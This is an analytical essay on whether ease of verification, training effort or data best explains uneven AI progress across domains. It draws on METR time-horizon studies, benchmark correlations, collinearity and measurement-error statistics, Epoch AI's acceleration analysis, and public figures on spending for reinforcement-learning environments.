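### METR's comparison of domains in 2025

METR's July 2025 study, which found computer use far behind software and mathematics, also shows how quickly a list of benchmarks shrinks. METR tested whether the exponential growth it had found in software tasks also occurred in other domains. It used existing benchmarks that had public scores for many leading models and some basis for estimating how long each task takes a person.

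METR assumed that a model's chance of success falls along an S-shaped curve as tasks take people longer, reaching 50% at the model's time horizon. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by a fixed factor, which averages about 1.8 on METR's software suite. A model with a one-hour horizon would succeed on 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. For multiple-choice tests, METR also allowed for lucky guesses.

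Some benchmarks had scores for individual tasks or for easy, medium and hard subsets, and METR used these scores to estimate both the horizon and the steepness of the curve. For benchmarks with only an overall score, METR used the average steepness from its software suite and found the horizon that would reproduce the score. When METR tried this shortcut on its own suite, the results were within a factor of two of the original estimates, and usually within 25%.

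METR says the study covers nine benchmarks, but its appendix describes eleven data sets. Six cover software, mathematics or science questions, two involve operating a computer, and one concerns Tesla's self-driving system. In the video benchmark, longer videos were hardly any harder for models, so METR concluded that a time horizon was not a suitable measure. The last, a set of robot-arm tasks, does not appear in the main results.

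That leaves three clusters: written reasoning and code, computer use, and driving. Within the first, most horizons lie between 50 and 200 minutes, a range of two doublings, while computer use is more than five doublings behind. These numbers imply a correlation above 0.9 within clusters. But that estimate is too high if we draw the clusters after seeing which benchmarks have similar horizons. It would be better to group the benchmarks beforehand, by the skills and data they involve. This approach might reasonably separate mathematics from software and produce four or five clusters.

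Some of the measurements also share a source of error. Thomas Kwa, who wrote the study, estimated the human times for one mathematics benchmark by attempting 28 of its questions, and got 24 right. He based the times for a second mathematics benchmark on his knowledge of the contest, which he had taken four times in high school. He based the times for a programming benchmark on his practice for job interviews. If Kwa is faster or slower than a typical professional, several horizons are wrong in the same direction.

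The driving data has a different weakness, which is that it covers only Tesla's cars. It comes from a website that collects reports of how far they travel before a person takes over. METR believes that Waymo, another self-driving company, is probably far ahead, so the slow growth in this cluster may reflect Tesla's progress more than progress in self-driving generally.

Three clusters are too few to answer the question of verifiability, and they vary too little in how easily their tasks can be checked. Software can score both the computer-use tasks and the mathematics problems, so automatic checkability can't explain the difference of more than five doublings between them. Only driving might count as hard to check, and if it came last of the three, that would happen by chance one time in three. METR's later work, such as the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, has measured software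 and research tasks much more thoroughly, but this makes the measurement of one cluster more precise without adding new ones.

### The general factor in benchmark scores

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the rest. Psychologists found the same pattern in people's test scores more than a century ago and named the shared element the *general factor*. Researchers often measure it with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmarks that accounts for the most variation between models.

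Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied this method to a leaderboard captured in July 2026. Across the 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks used, the first component accounts for 79% of the variation, and every pair of benchmarks is positively correlated. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. Pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, are correlated nearly as strongly as pairs from the same category.

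Krakauer gives a formula for turning such results into a number of dimensions. It divides the square of the components' total variance by the sum of their squared variances. Twelve components with equal variance would give 12, and a single component that accounted for all the variance would give 1. Zhu's data gives about 1.6.

Percentages from different studies aren't strictly comparable because the methods and benchmarks differ. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains that principal component analysis treats all variation as shared, while a factor model separates out the part specific to each benchmark, including measurement error. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers a more varied set of benchmarks and estimates many missing scores. Its first component accounts for only about half of the variation.

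Some of the agreement between benchmarks is trivial because, as Epoch AI points out, a 2025 model will beat a 2019 model on almost any test. Zhu tried to remove this effect by adjusting each benchmark for the models' release dates. In a model with three factors, the first factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty range for that fall includes no change. Krakauer compared models released in the same period and found that the first component's share dropped from 92% in 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after reasoning models arrived in late 2024. That could mean that models had begun to specialise, but the later period contains only four models.

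These correlations measure whether two benchmarks rank *models* alike, while the causal question is how far models have got in different *domains*. Suppose three models score 20, 40 and 60 on one benchmark and 2, 4 and 6 on another. The correlation is perfect, yet each model scores ten times higher on the first. Zhu sets every benchmark's average to zero before the analysis, as is usual, and this removes the differences in level that a theory of jaggedness should explain. None of these correlations should therefore be put into the effective sample size formula or taken as evidence that AI isn't jagged.

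The general factor does show that extra models add little information. Zhu's 96 configurations and 12 benchmarks produce 1,152 scores, but verifiability varies between benchmarks, not between models. If a new model has much the same strengths and weaknesses as the last, adding its scores mostly repeats measurements of the same domains.

The number of independent domains also depends on why scores rise together. Epoch AI contrasts two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, seemingly unrelated tasks depend on one underlying ability, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and scores rise together because customers want many abilities and developers pay for all of them. Domains would be closer to independent in the contingent world, although the same few companies would still decide how much to spend on each.

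Epoch AI's evidence for the contingent world is the second component in its data, which it nicknamed "Claudiness". Claude models from 2024 and 2025 did well on tasks that involve acting on a computer but were weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, which matches Anthropic's known focus on coding at the time. If that focus explains the pattern, work on coding carried over only partly to mathematics, and the two domains should count as more than one case. But the component was barely distinguishable from noise. As evidence against the contingent world, Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that models have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game that developers are unlikely to have trained them on. It still lists the cause of the correlations as an open question.

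Zhu's results are mixed too. Four of the 12 benchmarks imitate paid professional work or tasks done with software tools, and they do not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu set in advance. A simple average of the other benchmarks predicts 77% of the variation in these four. Allowing three factors raises this to 81%, but with a different family of prediction methods, it makes the predictions worse. Benchmarks of professional work therefore rank models much as academic tests do, though they may add a little information.

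### Which domains get benchmarks

The six domains are less informative because they aren't a fair sample of human work. As Wei pointed out, benchmarks that are hard to check tend not to become popular, and one that needs a panel of experts to judge every new model will have few results. METR noted in its 2025 study that management and nursing were the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and that its benchmarks left out most of the skills those jobs require.

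The leaderboard data has similar gaps. Zhu kept only benchmarks with scores for at least 60 models, which excluded one benchmark of professional tasks. Three more narrowly met this threshold, and only 103 of the 421 model configurations had scores on all three. Rules like this are sensible because missing scores can't be analysed, but they tend to remove the benchmarks that cost the most to run or mark.

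Benchmarks for hard-to-check domains often test only the parts that are easy to check. Scientists choose questions, design experiments and interpret ambiguous results, but the best-known science benchmark in METR's study, GPQA, consists of multiple-choice questions with an answer key. An analyst who labels science "hard to check" and uses GPQA to score it is matching the verifiability of research with the ability to answer multiple-choice questions. Models will then look strong in a domain labeled hard to check, and verifiability will seem to matter less than it does.

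Selection can also depend on how well models are likely to do. In notes METR published in January 2026, a main author of its original time-horizon paper says that benchmark developers mostly write tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within a year or two. Domains where progress looks remote are therefore likely to be missing. If most of those are hard to check, the hard-to-check domains that remain are the ones where models were already about to succeed, which again makes verifiability look less important. Epoch AI suspects a different bias, that benchmarks attract attention when the best models do badly on them. If that applies more to hard-to-check benchmarks, it would exaggerate the role of verifiability. It isn't clear which bias is larger.

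Even when domains are selected only for ease of checking, the estimated slope is less precise, because selection narrows the range of verifiability, the supposed cause. If the standard deviation of verifiability across benchmarked domains is half that across real work, an analyst needs four times as many independent domains for the same precision.

Building a benchmark can also change the domain it measures. The first good automatic benchmark for contract drafting could serve as a verifier in training, so the domain would no longer be hard to check.

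Some benchmarks avoid automatic scoring. Epoch AI mentions the Remote Labor Index, in which people compare AI systems' work on real freelance projects with work by human professionals, and a café that an AI agent owns and operates. These cover the domains missing from other benchmarks, but they add coverage slowly. The café is a single case study, and Epoch AI expects more benchmarks of this sort to take the form of repeated case studies.

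### Comparing tasks within one domain

If new domains are scarce, an analyst can instead compare easy-to-check and hard-to-check tasks within a domain. The correlation that made ten benchmarks worth little more than one helps here, because subtracting one score from the other cancels whatever the tasks share. If each score has a variance of *s*² and the correlation between them is *r*, the difference has a variance of 2*s*²(1 − *r*). That is 2*s*² for tasks from unrelated domains, where *r* = 0, and a fifth as much, 0.4*s*², for tasks from one domain with a correlation of 0.8.

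Comparing pairs of tasks within domains can also give stronger evidence in an exact test. Suppose each of six domains contains one easy-to-check and one hard-to-check type of task, and models do better on the easy-to-check type in all six. If ease of checking made no difference, this would happen one time in 64. With three easy-to-check domains and three hard-to-check ones instead, the strongest possible result would happen by chance one time in 20.

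In November 2026, OpenAI released estimates of how often its coding agents completed different kinds of research work without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives two of them, for the period from 1 August to 18 October. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of the time at writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. A headline in Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) described the agents as stumbling on "core software engineering". The two rates differ by 54 percentage points even though both are for AI research at one company, and the lower rate is for coding, supposedly a strong domain.

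Both figures come from one company over the same eleven weeks, so the gap between them can't be due to comparing an old model with a new one or OpenAI's models with Google's. The two kinds of work also draw on much of the same general knowledge about machine learning.

However, it isn't obvious whether serving code or training-run monitoring is easier to check. An engineer can run serving code, see whether it gives the right outputs and measure its speed. A warning about a training run may take days to confirm, and a problem that the agent misses may go unnoticed. That would make monitoring harder to check, yet the agents did better at it, contrary to what verifiability predicts. But one could also argue that monitoring comes with clear numerical signals, while serving code can pass its tests and still fail under heavy use. An analyst needs to rate the tasks before seeing the scores, because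 either rating is easy to defend afterwards.

Measured success may depend on how easy a task is to check. If OpenAI counts a task as a success when nobody had to step in, a training run with an unnoticed problem could count as a success, while serving code that crashes would not. Success rates on hard-to-check tasks would then be too high because people overlook the failures.

The tasks probably also differ in length and difficulty. In October, the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, so doubling the length went with a drop of 11 points. Length alone would have to differ enormously to produce a gap of 54 points, but longer tasks that also require detailed knowledge of OpenAI's systems might produce one that large. Researchers also choose what to delegate. OpenAI warned that changes in these choices could affect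 its comparison over time, in which success on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. These choices could also distort comparisons between types of task if researchers delegate routine monitoring but delegate serving code only when they are stuck on it.

More task types would help with some of this, because an analyst could match them by length and rate each one's verifiability in advance. That takes a lot of data. METR's original suite had about 170 tasks, which the METR author says was too few for some analyses of subsets. No matter how many task types OpenAI reported, they would all reflect one company's models, staff and priorities, so the results might not hold for law or medicine. OpenAI may also have trained its agents far more on one of these two tasks than on the other.

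## Separating predictors that move together

Unequal training effort is hard to rule out because it tends to accompany everything else that could help a model. Rodriguez (2026) argues in *The Anatomy of a Good Environment* that verifiability is only one of several properties that make a domain suitable for AI training, and that mathematics, code and board games "score high on all the axes simultaneously". Statisticians call this problem *collinearity*, where predictors move together too closely for anyone to estimate their separate effects well.

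In real data, verifiability and effort are rarely exactly equal, so the software will print a separate coefficient for each. But those coefficients may mean very little.

### Two opposite explanations of the same scores

All the numbers in the table below are invented. Verifiability, data and effort run from 0 to 10, and capability runs from 0 to 100. The last two columns give the capability predicted by two simple rules. The verifiability rule is 8 × verifiability + 2 × data, and the effort rule is 8 × effort + 2 × data.

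| Invented domain | Verifiability | Data | Effort | Capability | Verifiability rule | Effort rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 9 | 9 | 10 | 88 | 90 | 98 |
| Competition mathematics | 10 | 8 | 9 | 86 | 96 | 88 |
| Science questions | 8 | 8 | 7 | 84 | 80 | 72 |
| Legal drafting | 3 | 5 | 4 | 46 | 34 | 42 |
| Business advice | 3 | 4 | 2 | 25 | 32 | 24 |
| Choosing research directions | 2 | 2 | 3 | 20 | 20 | 28 |

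The verifiability rule is off by 5.8 points on average and the effort rule by 6.2. A rule that gives verifiability and effort a weight of 4 each is also off by 5.8. Even a rule in which effort lowers capability, with weights of 12 for verifiability, −4 for effort and 2 for data, is off by only 7.8.

Yet a company would act differently depending on which rule it followed. Suppose it could raise the verifiability of legal drafting from 3 to 9 while effort stayed the same. Capability would rise by 48 points under the verifiability rule but would not change under the effort rule.

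### How much precision collinearity costs

The *variance inflation factor* measures this loss of precision. For each predictor it is

1 / (1 − *R*²)

where *R*² is the share of that predictor's variation that the other predictors account for. If the others account for none of it, the factor is 1 and nothing is lost. As *R*² approaches 1, the predictor has almost no variation of its own and the factor grows without limit.

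With only two predictors, *R*² is the square of their correlation. Verifiability and effort have a correlation of 0.95 in the invented table, so *R*² is 0.90 and the variance of the estimate is about 10 times as large as it would be with uncorrelated predictors. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it is about 3.2 times as large. Data also moves with verifiability, and including it raises *R*² to 0.93, the variance factor to 15 and the standard error factor to 3.9.

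Extra domains can compensate because variance falls in proportion to the number of independent domains. But if two predictors have a correlation of 0.95, an analyst would need about 60 independent domains to match the precision of six domains with uncorrelated predictors. Counting related benchmarks as separate domains would overstate the effective sample size and make the shortage look smaller than it is.

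Collinearity does little harm to forecasts for domains that follow the usual pattern. If a new domain scored 5 on all three predictors, both rules would predict a capability of 50. An analyst can therefore predict accurately where AI will do well without knowing why.

With a standard error three or four times the normal size, a large effect of effort could easily fail to reach statistical significance. An analyst who controls for verifiability and finds no significant effect of effort therefore can't conclude that effort doesn't matter.

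### Why statistical techniques cannot supply the missing information

The econometrician Arthur Goldberger thought textbooks treated collinearity as more exotic than it is. In a parody from his 1991 textbook, which Giles (2011) reprints, he coined the word "micronumerosity" for having too few observations and described it in the solemn tone other authors used for collinearity. The two problems have the same consequences: estimates are imprecise, a few new observations can shift them drastically, and a real effect can look like zero.

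Collinearity is a shortage of information, which is the practical point of Goldberger's joke. He mocked tests that declare a sample too small only if it falls below some critical number, and the same objection applies to the common rule that a variance inflation factor above 10 is a problem. A factor of 10 may be harmless with thousands of independent cases, but with only six, even a factor of 3 may make the estimates too imprecise to use. The standard error already accounts for both the inflation factor and the number of cases.

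Goldberger's remedy was more data, but not "more of the same". Several popular techniques can be used without such data, but each replaces the missing information with an assumption.

*Stepwise selection* starts with the predictor most closely correlated with the outcome and adds others only if they improve the fit significantly. In the invented table, it would choose data, which has a correlation of 0.98 with capability, and then stop. The analyst would report that data explains the pattern, although neither of the two rules gives data much weight. If legal drafting had scored 36 instead of 46, the procedure would have chosen only verifiability, and the analyst would have reported that as the explanation instead.

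*Ridge regression* adds a penalty for large coefficients, usually the sum of their squares. Coefficients of 8 and 0 give a sum of 64, while 4 and 4 give 32. When two predictors are nearly interchangeable, the penalty therefore pushes their coefficients towards an equal split. The estimates are stable and often predict well, but the equal split comes from the penalty and would appear whichever predictor was the real cause.

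*Principal component analysis* can combine the three predictors into one. In the table, a single combination captures about 96% of their variation. That combination would predict capability well, but it wouldn't show which of the three predictors matters.

### How measurement error moves credit

Collinearity alone makes estimates imprecise but still right on average. Measurement error is worse because it systematically shifts some of the estimated effect of a badly measured predictor to a well-measured one.

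Suppose effort alone determines capability, so the true weights are 1 for effort and 0 for verifiability, and the two predictors have a correlation of 0.95. An analyst measures verifiability perfectly but measures effort with a *reliability* of 0.9, meaning that 90% of the variation in the measured scores is real and the rest is noise. Even with unlimited data, a regression would give verifiability a weight of 0.51 and effort a weight of 0.47. With a reliability of 0.7, the weights would be 0.77 and 0.19, so the factor with no effect would appear four times as important as the real cause.

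This happens because verifiability acts as a second measure of effort. It shares 90% of its variation with true effort, so it measures effort about as well as the analyst's own measure if that measure has a reliability of 0.9, and better if the reliability is 0.7.

*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) examines how often controlling for an imperfectly measured variable misleads researchers. Its example is the correlation between ice-cream sales and swimming-pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. Controlling for temperature should remove the correlation. But if the measure of temperature has a reliability of 0.40, the correlation falls only from 0.49 to 0.33, and ice cream still appears to contribute to the deaths.

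A larger sample makes the false conclusion more likely, because the wrongly attributed effect is more likely to reach statistical significance. Two significant coefficients also don't show that there are two separate causes. Westfall and Yarkoni found that when both predictors were noisy measures of a single underlying factor, each with a respectable reliability of 0.8, both came out significant in more than 65% of samples of 300. An analyst who finds that verifiability and data both appear to affect capability may therefore have measured one thing twice, such as how well a domain suits current training methods.

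Studies of AI probably overestimate the effect of verifiability relative to that of training spending, because outsiders can judge how hard an answer is to check by looking at the task but know much less about what developers spent on training.

The best remedy is a structural equation model, which includes the reliability of each predictor. Westfall and Yarkoni tried one on data from 604 people who had completed two personality questionnaires with overlapping traits. In ordinary regressions, both questionnaires' versions of extraversion often seemed to contribute separately to predicting behaviour, but they almost never did once the model allowed for measurement error.

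Six domains are too few to fit such a model with any confidence. An analyst can still assume several plausible reliabilities for the effort scores, repeat the calculation for each and report how much the weights change. Readers should know if verifiability's apparent effect disappears at an assumed reliability of 0.8.

### Ratings made with hindsight

Verifiability scores may contain bias as well as random error. Most people qualified to rate domains in 2026 know where AI succeeds, and many have heard that it succeeds where answers are easy to check. They may therefore give higher verifiability scores to domains where AI does well.

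Even honest raters can do this, because most domains contain both easy and hard things to check, and knowing how well AI performs can influence which ones a rater thinks of. A rater thinking of mathematics may picture a contest with an answer key and give it 10, or a long research proof that takes referees months and give it 5. For legal drafting, one rater may think of missing clauses and broken cross-references, which a program can find, while another thinks of whether the contract will protect the client in a dispute ten years later.

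Adding more raters won't remove the bias if they all share the same knowledge. Their scores will agree closely, so the ratings will look reliable. A structural equation model won't help either if it assumes that errors in the ratings are unrelated to capability.

To reduce the bias, raters can score descriptions of specific tasks before they see the results, and the analyst can publish those scores in advance. The analyst can also replace impressions with measurements. For the properties on Wei's list, these could include how often independent experts agree on which of two answers is better, how long a check takes and what it costs, and how often a quick check gives the same verdict as a careful one.

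*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* (2026) shows how hard it is to separate predictors that move together. It had GPT-5.4 explore the environment of each task in METR's two main sets and rate the task on about 25 factors, such as whether the model could easily check its score and whether the task resembled what developers train on. It then tested whether these factors predicted when four leading models would do better or worse than the task's length implied.

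The three factors that the author had named in advance as most promising all had small effects, and one effect was opposite to the expected direction. In a wider set of factors, whether a model could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew was the only one with a significant effect in the expected direction, and it was barely significant.

This is weak evidence against verifiability because nearly all the tasks were software tasks that a computer could grade. The confidence intervals were also wide, and the author suspects that several factors matter and "correlate with each other in complicated ways". Some of the factors were bound to correlate. For example, one of the three promising factors required both an easy way to estimate the score and no need for new ideas, so even a large effect would not have shown which of the two mattered.

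Using an AI as the rater doesn't remove hindsight, since language models learn from text that discusses what AI is good at. The instructions also asked GPT-5.4 to estimate, in the same answer, how much harder each task was for AI than for people, which could have influenced its other ratings. That is unlikely to explain why the study found almost nothing, but it would have been a serious objection to a positive result.

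### Epoch AI's study of acceleration

Comparing periods instead of domains runs into the same problem, because several things may change at once. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, examines four measures of progress:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score
- METR's 50% time horizon, on a logarithmic scale
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
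- an index built from WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems

For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a particular date. To compare them, it fitted each curve to results from early models, measured the curve's errors in predicting the next six months of results, then added the next result and repeated the process. It ran this comparison on four selections of the data, such as only record-setting models or only the main releases from three companies, and reached much the same conclusions each time.

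Three of the four measures had accelerated, all except WeirdML. Two straight lines fit best, one for *reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher, and their line rose two to three times as fast. Other accelerating curves also fit well, so the study does not establish an exact rate. In a later Epoch AI update, which includes models up to summer 2026, the leading reasoning models gained 14 points a year on the capabilities index, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

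The split doesn't show that reasoning itself caused the acceleration. Epoch AI points out that developers made several changes within a few months: models began writing out their reasoning, reinforcement learning became a larger part of training, and models used more computing power to answer each question. If every new model has all three changes, comparing new models with old ones shows only the combined effect.

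The study has a similar difficulty with domains. The three accelerating measures consist mainly of programming and mathematics. Epoch AI notes that developers had deliberately targeted both fields and that computers can easily check work in them, so the result is consistent with either explanation. The measures also overlap, since the general index includes mathematics and coding benchmarks, so they provide fewer than three independent confirmations.

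### Why WeirdML might not have accelerated

WeirdML looks like the exception that could separate verifiability from effort. According to its own page, *WeirdML*, the benchmark has 17 tasks in which a model must write a program that learns from a small, unfamiliar dataset. In one, the program must recognise a shape from 512 points, many of them noise, after training on 1,000 examples. A computer scores the program against hidden answers. Only six of the tasks have been described in detail, which makes it harder for developers to train on the rest.

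WeirdML is easy to check, but a single straight line fitted its results best. This suggests that ease of checking alone is not enough to make progress accelerate.

Epoch AI suggests that progress on this test has not accelerated because developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on such restricted conditions, in which models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. If so, progress on checkable tasks accelerates only when developers train on something similar. But nobody outside the companies has confirmed how much they trained on such tasks, and the explanation relies partly on the lack of acceleration it is supposed to explain.

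The restrictions may instead matter because they limit how often a model can check its work. A developer can easily score a WeirdML program, but the model learns its score only after each of its five submissions. In coding work, it can usually run tests without such a limit. *Agentic WeirdML* gives models the same 17 tasks with a graphics processor and the training data, and lets them experiment before submitting. Claude Opus 4.7's score rose from 76.4% to 87.9% and GPT-5.5's from 84.9% to 88.3%. Most of the gain came from doing well more consistently, and the models rarely beat the best existing score on a task. If this reading is right, verifiability still matters, but in the sense of what a model can check as it works. However, two models from the same month can't show whether progress would have accelerated with tools. Testing that would require running older models in the same setup.

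A ceiling could also hide an acceleration. The best score any model has achieved on each task averages 92.3% across tasks, so the strongest models have little known room to improve, and some of the easier tasks are already close to solved. This is probably a minor factor in the April study, because GPT-5.5 came out a week after it and Epoch AI had adjusted the scores for the ceilings on individual tasks.

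Or WeirdML's tasks may suit reasoning models less well than ordinary programming does. *WeirdML time horizons*, written by the benchmark's creator, suggests that two tasks can take a person equally long for different reasons. One needs a lot of routine code, where AI has a huge advantage, while the other needs a clever idea and then very little code. If WeirdML contains more of the second kind, its steady trend would be evidence that task structure matters.

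All these explanations assume that WeirdML really did not accelerate, and there may be too little data to show that. Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models. When models come out at a steady rate, halving the period makes the standard error of a trend's slope about 2.8 times as large, because there are fewer models and they are closer together in time. With a slope measured this imprecisely, only a very large change of pace would be detectable.

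The benchmark's author reached a similar conclusion another way. He asked four language models to estimate how long each task would take a person, then used the estimates to calculate time horizons for ten record-setting models from June 2023 to February 2026. The horizon doubled every 4.8 months (95% interval 3.8 to 5.8), which is between METR's older doubling time of about seven months and its newer one of about four. He saw no speedup in 2024, when METR's trend accelerated, but he gave this little weight because he had only "a couple of models" from before then. The estimates of human time are also uncertain, since his own for three tasks were between an eighth and a third of the language models'.

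Low statistical power is the explanation to rule out first, because it assumes nothing special about WeirdML or how developers train. Until someone rules it out, the benchmark is only weak evidence that ease of checking is not enough by itself.

### What a case needs to separate the predictors

Domains where the predictors don't move together are the useful ones for separating them. Suppose we add a seventh domain to the invented table, with a verifiability of 9, an effort of 3 and data of 5. The verifiability rule predicts a capability of 82 and the effort rule predicts 34, a 48-point difference that is far larger than either rule's usual error. Adding this domain also lowers the correlation between verifiability and effort from 0.95 to 0.73, and the variance inflation factor for the two falls from about 10 to about 2.

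The estimate would then depend heavily on that one domain, so anything else unusual about it could be mistaken for an effect of verifiability or effort. It would be much better to have several such domains that are unusual for different reasons. Some should have the reverse pattern, with heavy training and answers that are hard to check.

The analyst should also compare each of these domains with a familiar one whose tasks are about as difficult, require similar reasoning and differ mainly in the factor under study. Models should score well above zero and well below the maximum, or a real difference may not show up. Testing a claim about acceleration also requires enough models from before the supposed change. The analyst should choose the domains and write down what each explanation predicts before seeing the scores.

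Obscure programming languages meet some of these conditions, because tests can check the same program in any language, while the amount of published code varies enormously between languages. Epoch AI reports that on MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models rebuild existing software, models do nearly as well in little-used languages as in widely used ones. Neglected puzzles provide a contrast in effort. One example is the undisclosed game in Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles*, whose puzzles have an answer key and closely resemble the group's chess puzzles.

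Neither case is a perfect test, because skills can carry over from other domains. A model that has learned to program in Python can use most of that skill in a rarer language, and practice at chess or mathematics may help with an unfamiliar game. To count either as a low-effort case, an analyst has to know both whether developers ignored the domain and how much training carries over from elsewhere.

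## Training effort that outsiders cannot see

Nobody outside the AI companies knows how much training any one domain receives. Without that figure, an analyst cannot control for effort in a regression or confirm that developers neglected a domain such as Epoch AI's undisclosed game.

The public does know a little about each part of training effort.

| Part of effort | What is public | What is missing |
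|---|---|---|
| Training tasks and the software they run in | Typical prices, names of suppliers, some suppliers' revenue | How many tasks each developer uses in each domain |
| Computing power | Rough totals for some companies | How much goes to each domain |
| Curated data | Some counts for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download | The mix of subjects in closed models |
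| Staff and expert time | Job advertisements and hourly rates | Hours worked on each domain |

### The market for training tasks

The best public account of the first part comes from Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people for Epoch AI in early 2026. They spoke to people at the largest AI developers, at newer labs and at startups that sell *environments*. An environment is the setting a model works in during reinforcement learning, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program. Each task in it has an instruction and a grader. The interviewees are anonymous and some of them sell environments, so their forecasts of booming demand deserve some caution. The prices they reported are more credible, because buyers and sellers gave similar figures.

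| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a simple website | About $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One supplier's contract | Often six or seven figures per quarter |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |

Spending is a poor guide to how much training a domain gets. At these prices, a $400,000 contract could buy 200 tasks or 2,000, and a developer that insists on exclusive rights pays several times more for the same tasks. The price also excludes computing power. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, which builds environments, that developers spend about $2,400 on computing for each task they train on. The purchase price is therefore about 8% of the total cost of buying and using a $200 task, and about 45% for a $2,000 task.

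The first environments were for mathematics and coding, which still have the most. The fastest growth was in office work, such as filing expense reports, updating customer records and building spreadsheets. One founder who sells to the labs said they concentrate on "what's valuable and what is quantifiable". This is close to Karpathy's formula and supports Toner's view that work that is easy to grade attracts effort.

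Buyers also want graders that models can't cheat, and skills that carry over between tasks. The second preference may be causing training effort in mathematics and coding to diverge. One interviewee thought that demand for mathematics "might be shrinking", and a founder said that mathematics tasks are easy to produce but improve other abilities less. Mathematics is no harder to check than before, so a real fall in effort there would help separate the effects of training effort and ease of checking. Two remarks are not enough to establish such a fall, especially since developers can easily write mathematics tasks themselves.

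Interviewing every supplier would still leave large gaps. Developers build some environments in-house, partly to keep their training priorities confidential. Suppliers often don't know whether a customer uses an environment for reinforcement learning or to generate worked examples for a model to imitate.

Companies also buy in different ways. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies, while OpenAI uses fewer suppliers but spends more on data overall. Which of the two ranks higher therefore depends on whether one counts suppliers or spending. At Google DeepMind, individual research teams drive the purchases.

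OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites to train its ChatGPT Agent, and developers reuse such copies for later models. A company could therefore buy no new training material for web browsing in 2026 and still train its models heavily on that skill.

### Spending figures from 2026

Barber and Denain's figure for spending on environments comes from a 2025 plan. The Information had reported that Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Newer figures record actual sales, but they cover more than environments.

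Mercor recruits professionals to write tasks and grade models' answers. It took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it (roughly $560 million) from developers of foundation models, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. In November, Mercor raised another $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, its chief executive announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026). Chinese developers also buy from American suppliers. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, with no separate figure for environments.

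Computing still costs far more. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend around $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. These totals show that effort is growing, but none separates spending on coding from spending on law or medicine.

### A jump in chess

A choice about training data can look like general progress to anyone who sees only the finished model. In his interview with Sequoia Capital, Karpathy recalled that the models' chess improved a lot between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and that many people took this for a general gain in ability. He attributed the improvement to "a huge amount of chess data" that someone at OpenAI had decided to add, though he hedged with "I think" and said he had seen the information on the internet.

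OpenAI's own papers confirm part of this. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) declines to describe how the company built its dataset. But according to an appendix to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a different subject, GPT-4's initial training included chess games only between players rated 1800 or higher, a strong club standard, so someone selected the chess data for quality. The paper doesn't give the number of games or compare it with GPT-3.5's, so it can't show that extra data caused the jump.

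The jump is also less clear than the anecdote suggests. In 2023, the computer scientist Mathieu Acher had several GPT models play hundreds of games against chess programs. A version of GPT-3.5 that continues text rather than chats played at a rating of about 1750. The chat version of GPT-4 was much less reliable. So at least some of the apparent difference between model generations must have come from how OpenAI trained models for conversation or how users presented the game.

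Chess was equally easy to check throughout, so a change in verifiability can't explain these differences. An analyst who didn't know about the selected games might still have credited verifiability for the improvement, since chess is easy to check and AI got better at it quickly.

### What METR could not publish

An evaluator with privileged access can see more of what developers do but may not be free to publish it. After eleven weeks of work, METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and conversations with its researchers.

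Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists what METR saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

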